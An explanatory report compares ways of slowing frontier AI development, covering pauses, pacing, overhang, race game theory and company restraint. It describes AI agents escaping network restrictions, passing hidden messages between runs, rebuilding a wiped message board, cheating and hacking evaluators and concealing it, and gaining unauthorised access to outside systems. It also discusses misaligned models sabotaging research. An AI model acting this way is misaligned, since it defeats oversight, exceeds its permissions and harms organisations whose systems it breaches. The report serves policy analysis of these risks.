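# Ways to slow frontier AI development: direct obstruction and awareness-raising compared

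## What it means to slow AI, and two ways of doing it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Few companies or state projects can do this work. The leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a handful of rivals in the United States, with Chinese companies some months behind. Since at least 2023, researchers, campaigners and some of the developers' employees have argued that the models are improving faster than anyone can make them safe. Their proposals for slowing the work range from a company postponing a training run to regulation, treaties, street blockades and sabotage by states. Some of these would work by persuading people, and others by cutting developers off from something they need, whether or not anyone is persuaded.

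### What frontier development consumes

Developers need compute, the chips and processing time used to train and run models, and electricity to power it. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the Colossus supercomputer in Memphis requires about 300 megawatts and took 122 days to build, though a year or two is more typical for a site of that kind. It puts the time for a very large data centre, with perhaps a million chips and a demand of more than a gigawatt, at one to three years, and the lead time for Meta's Hyperion cluster at four or five. These projects need land, grid connections and building permits, which gives local officials a say in AI development that they would not have with ordinary software.

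Frontier AI developers employ relatively few people. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* put the staff of each leading American developer in the single-digit thousands. Progress also depends on new ideas. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark observe that ideas on the level of the Transformer, the architecture behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Investors fund this work, so they also have some influence over it.

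The remaining input is government permission. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

The mix of inputs is changing, which did much to make the speed of AI a public issue in 2026. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies apply the term to any contribution by AI to the next model, while others reserve it for a process that runs without people. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts how the phrase spread on social media after Anthropic published Favaro and Clark's report in June. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into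 the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a narrower test that is easier to interpret, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

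People still chose the problems and judged the results. But in September Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, under human supervision. By then, several heads of AI companies had joined their employees in calling for a slower pace. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

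If AI models come to do all AI research, this would affect the choice of strategy as well as the urgency. Anthropic expects that the pace would then depend entirely on compute and on how efficiently the models use it. Drawing researchers away from the field would become much less effective, while limiting chips or electricity would remain effective.

### Slowing, pausing, pacing and stopping

In this report, slowing AI means any reduction in the rate at which dangerous AI capabilities arrive, from a small delay to a permanent stop. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept customers from using the two models for some weeks, but it did not in itself prevent Anthropic from training the next one, so a delay of that sort may not slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities at all.

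In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace argued for taking the idea seriously when few people in AI safety did. She distinguished three senses of slowing. The first is less AI progress overall, as would happen if general funding fell. The second is a shift of effort from work that leads towards dangerous systems to other work, for instance because researchers and funders grow wary of very large models. The third is that developers halt whole categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which for some systems might mean forever.

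The three have different side effects. A general fall in funding would probably hit safety research too, and slowing AI helps much less if safety research slows by the same amount. A shift of effort avoids this problem, and could count as slowing even if total spending on AI rose. Halting a category targets the danger most directly, but someone has to define the category and decide what evidence of safety is good enough.

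A pause is a halt to a defined kind of AI development for a set time or until a condition is met. The open letter of March 2023 that made the idea famous called for a pause of at least six months on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead makes the halt depend on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anthropic argues that a pause is credible only if its terms specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

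A stop has no planned end, but it can be hard to distinguish from a conditional pause, because the condition may never be met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Whether someone reads this as a long pause or a stop depends on whether they think the consensus will come in, say, ten years or never.

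Pacing limits the rate of capability gains without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down but called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". It also lists, separately from pacing, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. One such limit is a waiting period, a set time during which a developer may not use a new model to improve later ones.

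In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to allow time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, Lifland would resume the work, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. Lifland and Amodei both want slower progress, but they disagree about whether any of this work should halt.

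### Obstruction and awareness-raising

Direct obstruction slows AI by blocking, damaging or withholding something that developers need. Awareness-raising slows AI by changing what the public, officials or AI workers believe, and therefore what they choose to do. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the act would still delay AI if nobody changed their mind.

Grace complained that talk of slowing AI makes people think of "industrial sabotage or terrorism", and listed less dramatic options. Some are awareness-raising, such as convincing researchers and funders to stop, building compelling demonstrations of risk, and writing science fiction about it. Others are obstruction, such as using trade rules to reduce the supply of compute, or having journals certify results but withhold the details. The physicist Leo Szilárd and colleagues made a similar arrangement in the 1940s to keep nuclear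 research from helping Germany. One option, paying people to stop even if they do not agree, fits neither definition well.

Other cases are harder to classify. A hunger strike outside a developer's office is awareness-raising, although it looks confrontational, because it withholds nothing the developer uses and causes no delay unless it moves people. A blockade staged for cameras is obstruction in form but mostly depends on persuasion. It obstructs work only until the police clear it, and a few lost hours at one office hardly affect a project that lasts months. Any larger effect must come from people who see the pictures.

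A resignation withdraws labour that developers need, but when one person leaves a staff of thousands, the loss is tiny. On 9 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the days that followed. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that public endorsement of the view by key staff still at Anthropic was new. All of this is awareness-raising, though it is harder to say how much of it Coxon caused, because the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in the same days. If half of a developer's researchers resigned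 together, the loss of labour would matter in its own right, and resigning would become obstruction.

Obstruction deprives developers of something they need, whatever the motives of the people behind it. A council that refuses a building permit for a data centre denies the developer a site, even if every councillor is indifferent to AI and worried only about water or noise. A ban on exporting chips likewise withholds compute from foreign developers without changing their opinions, and the officials behind it may want to protect a national lead rather than slow AI in general.

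Permits and export bans also show how awareness-raising can lead to obstruction, since officials usually refuse a permit or ban exports because a campaign has convinced them to. Awareness-raising can work without obstruction when it persuades developers to slow down voluntarily. But it often needs obstruction as well, because developers who aren't persuaded will carry on until somebody withholds something they need. Both mechanisms can therefore contribute to the same delay, and any comparison of them has to avoid counting it twice.

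Direct obstruction and awareness-raising can each be lawful or unlawful, and the people responsible can act openly or hide their identities. An export ban is lawful obstruction and a blockade is usually unlawful obstruction, while an employee who leaks confidential documents to warn the public may break the law to raise awareness. Covert interference is direct obstruction whose author or existence is hidden, such as sabotage by a state, while permit refusals and export bans are open. Awareness-raising needs an audience, but its authors can remain anonymous. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier* shows 267 of the 1,134 signatories at that point as anonymous.

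### How to judge a delay

The obvious way to measure a slowdown is by its length, and proposals differ by orders of magnitude. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, while Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The length should be how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. A data centre that opens a year late does not delay them by a year if its owner can rent chips elsewhere.

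The effect of a measure also depends on which developers it slows. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A measure that holds back only the leader, and for longer than its lead, mainly changes who leads. If the leader was also the most careful developer, the delay may leave the world worse off.

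A delay may not last if it creates an overhang, which is unused compute or ideas that build up during a pause and allow a fast jump when it ends. Suppose a developer would normally increase its training compute tenfold each year, but a rule limits it to doubling. After two years, its compute has grown fourfold instead of a hundredfold, so it has 1/25 of what it would have had. If the rule then lapses, how quickly the developer can catch up depends on how much hardware was built in the meantime. It can catch up quickly if chip factories and builders kept working during the restriction, because the machines already exist. More of the delay survives if the restriction worked by preventing construction, since the developer still faces the usual years of building.

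A strategy may also lead developers to hide their AI work. Agreements to slow down rely on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping to an agreed limit. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. A measure that delays development by three months but leads developers to hide their work might make every later agreement harder to verify.

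Social cost covers the harm a strategy does along the way: injuries, damaged property, lost income, public distrust, and delayed benefits. The harm from delay is easy to overlook. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

The remaining criterion is when the delay occurs. A month gained shortly before dangerous systems arrive may be worth more than a month gained years earlier. Suppose the rate at which safety researchers produce useful results depends on how capable the best available models are. Holding capabilities still for a month then adds a month of safety work at the current rate, so later months are worth more if that rate rises with capability.

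There are good reasons to think that it does. Researchers can study the flaws of the models that matter instead of guessing at them from weaker ones. Amodei wrote of the proposals to slow down in 2023 that studying alignment on the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Better models can also do some of the alignment research. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected performance in a week, and a team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, but it is fairly clear that models are becoming more useful for this research. Officials and companies should also see the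 danger more clearly late in the process, and a developer with time to spare can use it to make one particular model safe.

Slowing AI early still has some advantages. Some work takes years however good the models are. Anthropic notes, for example, that the infrastructure and trust behind nuclear verification regimes took decades to build. Slowing down may also get harder as more money and more governments become involved. Mostly, nobody has to choose between slowing AI now and slowing it later, because a law that slows it now makes a similar law later more likely. The main exception is a leading company's head start. If the company uses up a six-month lead by pausing today, it can't use that lead to pause when its models are more dangerous.

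In practice, nobody can be sure when the late months have begun, and some leading AI researchers think they may be short. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported their warning that the world is not ready for a rapid "intelligence explosion". A strategy's preparation time counts against it, because a campaign or treaty that takes five years to mature will come too late if delay is most needed in two years.

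## Whether slowing down would help

The case for slowing AI depends on five claims. Developers who carry on at full speed run a serious risk of catastrophe. More time would reduce that risk. A sudden jump in capabilities when the restraint ends would not cancel the gain. Careful developers can slow down without handing the lead to reckless ones. The extra safety is worth more than the cures and wealth it would delay. A critic who can refute any one of these claims has a good reason to oppose slowing.

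Surveys of AI researchers give a rough idea of the risk. In 2022 Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a later survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which 38% to 51% put the chance of a disaster on that scale at 10% or more. People who think such fears are silly will see no point in slowing down. Others accept that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only if AI development slows down, but still oppose slowing it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith says that their plan for those scenarios amounts to dying. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

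### More time and safer AI

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because of the question "what would you do with the extra time?" That year's models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a fuller argument against a pause in September 2023. Alignment research, the effort to make AI models pursue the goals their developers intend, depends on testing ideas and correcting them. Belrose said a pause would limit those tests to models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well. As evidence, Belrose cited the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when the field had no general-purpose model to experiment on and produced theories that Belrose considered useless or misleading. Belrose also expected a pause to drive research underground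 or into less careful countries, and to end in a sudden jump in capabilities. Without a pause, Belrose argued, progress would probably stay gradual, and researchers could use each generation of models to help check the next.

Much of Belrose's argument against a pause no longer holds. A pause now would leave researchers with models that work as agents and sometimes misbehave badly. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Gradual progress also no longer looks like the default. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, so the jump that Belrose feared at the end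 of a pause may come even without a pause. Belrose's doubts about whether a pause would cover every country, or the chip industry, hold up better.

The incident and the acceleration persuaded Amodei to favour pacing. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would also allow outside evaluators, who come first in his three-step plan, to check the work, and the public to debate how to use the technology. In November, Amodei explained that he still rejects a full pause because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely.

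Others think Amodei asks for far too little. Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI models speeding up the research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop the car. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but changed the figure to 85 after seeing the details in November. But stopping helps only if the fog then lifts, meaning that researchers learn something during the halt. The main dispute is over how fast the danger falls as researchers get more time, which nobody has measured. Quick progress seems plausible on problems where people can score a solution, but much less certain where nobody can tell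 whether a solution works.

Slowing AI development could also slow safety research. A commenter on *We can prevent progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is confident that the American government would hinder AI with red tape, but suspects that this would slow safety work even more. Grace argues that ignorant regulation can still slow things down effectively, since it takes less understanding to disrupt something than to make it run well. By the same reasoning, ignorant regulation could also disrupt safety research. Carlsmith would prefer rules that always permit alignment research and let a developer proceed once it has shown that the next step is safe. Such rules are hard to run between rival states, because the inspectors who judge the evidence would learn the developer's most valuable secrets.

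Grace thinks that a delay of even a year or two could help a lot. In that time, safety researchers keep working and relations between governments change. Public opinion can also shift quickly, as it did over the coronavirus in February 2020, and that could win further delay.

### The overhang

A pause rarely stops every kind of progress that feeds into AI. In 2023 Belrose observed that most pause proposals left out chip development. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, chips would be 16 times as cost-effective after a ten-year pause on training, and developers could use them as soon as the limits lapsed. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with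 a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

A partial halt may achieve little. Anthropic, for example, has delayed its next training run, but its other research continues. The AI Futures Project's model estimates that a six-week training delay of this kind would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

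Some people conclude that developers should go as fast as they can now. They argue that if developers use each advance immediately, no single party can suddenly get ahead by exploiting a backlog of unused advances, and the public has a more accurate idea of what AI can do. Grace found this argument plausible but thought it could go either way.

This arithmetic is a stronger argument against long pauses than short ones. At the same rates, a one-year pause would make chips about 1.3 times as cost-effective and reduce the compute that algorithms need to about 35% of its earlier level, a combined gain of less than fourfold. Algorithmic progress would probably also slow during a pause, since researchers need compute for their experiments. An overhang is most dangerous if all the limits lapse at once. Carlsmith prefers limits that stay in force and let developers advance one step at a time, and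 advises against picturing a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. Belrose had considered a gradual reopening but doubted that governments would manage it, because the pressure to lift the limits quickly would grow as other countries caught up. This problem is serious for a country that pauses alone, but smaller if its rivals also pause.

### Rivals and races

In an essay released as an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that people who build AI and people who worry about it go to the same parties, as if Exxon and Greenpeace both belonged to a "fossil fuel community". Grace summarises Alexander's reasons for disliking a slowdown: campaigners would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies, leaving the future to others; coordinating with the whole world looks extremely hard; and agitating against AI developers would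 betray friends whose goodwill helps to get safety taken seriously. Grace replied that most researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so caution is in their interest. The worry about losing friends has faded now that more than half of surveyed AI researchers favour slowing or stopping.

People still fear losing an AI race. Grace responded by asking what kind of race it is. In a simple arms race between two players, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a player who ends up with more weapons takes everything the other has, worth 10. A player who builds alone therefore gains 9, and the other loses 10. If both build, neither takes anything and each loses 1. Each player is therefore better off building, whatever the other does.

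Now suppose that building AI may also cause a disaster that costs everyone 10. If disaster is certain as soon as anyone builds, a builder loses 11, and no sensible player builds. With a 50% chance of disaster, the expected payoffs lie halfway between those two games. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **A does not build** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

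A player who builds alone gets −1 on average, because building subtracts 1 and there is a 50% chance of losing 10 in the disaster and a 50% chance of taking 10 from the other player. A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10 either way, to the disaster or to the rival. Each player does best by making the same choice as the other.

The same reasoning works for any chance of disaster, p. If B does not build, A gets 10(1 − p) − 10p − 1 = 9 − 20p from building and 0 from holding back, so building pays only when p is below 45%. If B builds, A gets −1 − 10p from building and −10 from holding back, so building pays when p is below 90%. This gives three ranges:

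- Below 45%, building always pays, as in an arms race.
- Between 45% and 90%, it pays to match the other player.
- Above 90%, not building always pays.

Carlsmith compares games of the middle kind to a stag hunt, in which hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter does so too. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has a strong reason to rush too. If it expects the rival to hold back, rushing would raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may well not be worth that.

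Mutual restraint is stable in such a game, but the players need to trust each other. With Grace's payoffs and a 50% chance of disaster, a player should build if the other is more than 20% likely to build. With a 70% chance of disaster, that threshold rises to about 71%. Carlsmith therefore worries about self-fulfilling prophecies, since a government that announces that its rival will never cooperate gives the rival a reason to race.

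Grace chose the numbers for illustration, and the result depends heavily on them. At the 5–10% risk that the median researcher reported, Grace's payoffs produce an ordinary arms race. But they treat defeat by a rival as equal to extinction. If extinction is scored at −100 and defeat stays at −10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, which is within the researchers' range. The upper threshold stays at 90% because the model assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If each project could fail independently, joining the race would raise the total risk, and holding back could be the best choice at much lower levels of risk.

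The model also leaves out the purpose of delay, which is to make a later attempt safer. Both players know the risk and agree on it, unlike real governments. There are also only two players, whereas Grace quotes a warning from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that two years after the leader could destroy the world, five others could as well.

In a more elaborate model by Grace, players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, misaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts everything into capabilities. A player who puts everything into safety gives up any chance of finishing first, but this is still the best choice because half of the safety work also benefits the rival, and losing to a fairly safe AI is better than winning with an unsafe one. With other plausible numbers, the answer changes. Grace concludes only that the case for racing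 is far from obvious, which seems right.

### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues go further and claim that two self-interested states could each prefer a moratorium. In their model, each state chooses to race or to pause. The outcome depends on how far one state leads the other, the winner's advantage W (from 0 for none to 1 for winner-takes-all), the technological uncertainty σ, and the harm C from losing control of a superintelligent AI. They measure C on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Racing is safe with probability s, which they set at 0.85, and it makes a state faster by B = (1 − s)/σ.

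If r is the rival's chance of winning when both states follow the same policy, a state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ W(1 − e^−B)r / (1 − s) − 1,

and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)r / (1 − s) − 1.

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give the following minimum values of C:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
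|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a mutual pause is stable once loss of control is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but it requires the two states to trust each other until the ratio reaches 8.9. Uncertainty about the technology and a smaller prize both make a pause easier to sustain. When the states are unevenly matched, the one behind is harder to keep in the pause. With the values in the first row, a state far behind will break a mutual pause unless C is above about 4.2, while the leader will pause at almost any value of C.

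A government that took extinction seriously would surely rate it more than four times as bad as victory is good. Two other assumptions in the model are weaker. The first is that a state that pauses and later builds superintelligence does so with no risk, although people disagree about whether time makes AI safe. The second ties the danger of racing to the speed gained, so a state that sees little danger in racing also expects little advantage from it. Real officials may well think that racing is both much faster and nearly safe. If the risk in the first row falls to 1% and the speed advantage stays the same, C has to reach about 38 before even a mutual pause is stable, so the result depends on what governments believe.

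Roussel and colleagues think states' beliefs about AI risk are moving in the right direction. They cite open letters, polls in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and two events from 2023: 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, and the United States issued an executive order on AI safety. This is good evidence of wider concern, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They accept that the present situation is mostly competitive. They treat each state as a single rational player, which leaves out elections and the separate interests of ministries and companies.

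Enforcing a moratorium could itself be dangerous. Belrose opposed even a successful global pause, arguing that the institutions needed to enforce it might lead to permanent tyranny. Carlsmith shares some of this concern. Governments can monitor large data centres fairly easily, but to be confident that nobody anywhere is secretly improving algorithms, they would need surveillance that Carlsmith finds extremely scary. Carlsmith guesses that, without such surveillance, controls on compute could delay dangerous AI for at least a few years, but probably not for decades.

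### Technologies that people have held back

Grace thinks that people exaggerate how hard it is to resist a profitable technology. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Concern about safety or ethics has also slowed nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Biologists declared a moratorium on some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed guidelines for the rest. Lack of effort can also delay a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

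How far past cases of restraint apply to AI depends on why restraint worked in each. A single regulator could block the strep vaccine trials, and no government feared that a rival would become dominant by developing the vaccine first. Human genetic engineering is a closer match. Grace argues that it would make countries more competitive, yet they have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement to hold back, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But its benefits would arrive much later than AI's, because an edited child takes twenty years to grow up, while a better AI model can earn money within weeks. Nuclear weapons offered an obvious military advantage, and the great powers built thousands of them before agreeing to limits. Those powers had more success in stopping other countries from getting the bomb than in giving it up themselves, which is discouraging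 if the aim is to restrain the leaders in AI.

Restricting a technology is also easier before many people depend on it. Governments could restrict genetically modified crops at little economic cost while few farmers grew them, whereas whole economies run on fossil fuels. More companies have come to rely on AI since Grace wrote, so it has become more like fossil fuels. A limit on new frontier models would at least let those companies keep the models they already use.

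### The cost of waiting

The strep vaccine ban may have led to many deaths, and delaying AI could lead to far more. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths.

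Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years. The result also depends on counting only expected years of life. By that measure, it would also be better to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

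The choice between building superintelligence now and never building it is artificial, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety improves with time. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longest when safety research progresses moderately slowly. It is short if research goes very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In many scenarios, he favours moving quickly to the threshold of superintelligence and pausing briefly there.

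Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Carlsmith also gives weight to future generations, who lose everything if humanity dies out but very little if superintelligence arrives some years later. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation at about 0.1%. Even if a safe superintelligence would end both dangers completely, another year of delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points, and for civilisation if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.1 points. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve reductions this large for some years, though maybe not for decades. Grace points out that narrower AI systems could also produce some of the cures in the meantime, which would reduce the harm from waiting.

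The longest proposals are harder to justify. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, the twelve-year delay would, at Carlsmith's rates, add about nine percentage points of risk for people now alive and a little over one for civilisation. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is 30% could accept either increase. If they think it is 5%, the delay could remove at most five points of risk, so they could support waiting until 2040 only for the sake of people not yet born.

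## Restraint by the companies themselves

Voluntary restraint means that a developer limits its own frontier work when no law requires it to. It can start sooner than any other kind of slowing because a chief executive who becomes convinced of the danger can order it the same day. A unilateral delay binds only the company that announces it. Under a coordinated limit, several developers each agree to hold back if the others do. AI workers have also asked government to build the means of slowing AI later, which prepares for restraint but does not itself slow development.

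### From the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident to Anthropic's delay

All of these came up in 2026, after agents at OpenAI escaped its control. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a United Nations scientific panel's conclusions about the incident. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and rebuilt the service they had been using, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. Engineers had seen some of the traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance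 until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

The incident interrupted the tests and delayed OpenAI somewhat. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about Anthropic's delay believes that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn. But a company that stops to repair a breach may not slow down when its work is going well.

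On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they proposed no speed, date or trigger. They wrote only that society "may need the option to buy time". ABC7 reported this as a stronger demand in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

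*Pacing the Frontier* later had 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. Some of these people could slow their own company's research directly, but they petitioned a government instead. Leo Gao of OpenAI explained in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

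In September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
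- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step, the only one it could take alone. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment, Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details still needed work. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September "advocated similar steps across the industry", according to Amodei. Outside evaluators make a slowdown easier to verify, but a company can admit them without slowing down.

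Anthropic's measures in November included delaying the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which delayed some launches. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

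The transfer of staff has received less attention than the delay but may matter more, because only some of a developer's few thousand employees work on capabilities. Losing them will matter less, however, as AI models take over the research. The halt to general releases probably does the least to slow dangerous capabilities, since Anthropic can still use the models internally.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone would expose such a public pretence. The evaluators inside the company may be able to tell, if their access covers training plans.

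### How a waiting period works

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers may test and study the new model but not use it to improve later ones. Amodei suggests that legislation start with a period of 60 to 90 days and give an agency the power to lengthen it substantially.

The rule targets the loop in which each model helps to build the next. If models become twice as useful for research every *D* days, a waiting period of *W* days leaves researchers with models that are 2^(*W*/*D*) times less useful than the newest. With a doubling time of a year, a 60-day wait leaves them with models only 1.12 times less useful. With a doubling time of 30 days, the same wait leaves them with models 4 times less useful. The rule therefore hardly affects slow progress but holds back an intelligence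 explosion, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also points out. Someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will be fast should expect to lose little by accepting the rule.

The wait also gives researchers time to find a model's flaws before it influences its successor, and it delays a misaligned model's chance to sabotage research or train the next model to share its goals. The length of the wait matters. OpenAI's engineers took about two months from the first suspicious traffic to understand what was going on. A flaw that takes as long to recognise would go unnoticed throughout a 14-day wait, though perhaps not a 90-day one.

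Someone has to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this by examining what the model is doing. It would like to exempt safety research, but not if companies could exploit the exemption too easily. Deciding which models count is similarly difficult, because a developer that improves a model in many small steps may never have to admit that any one of them advanced the frontier.

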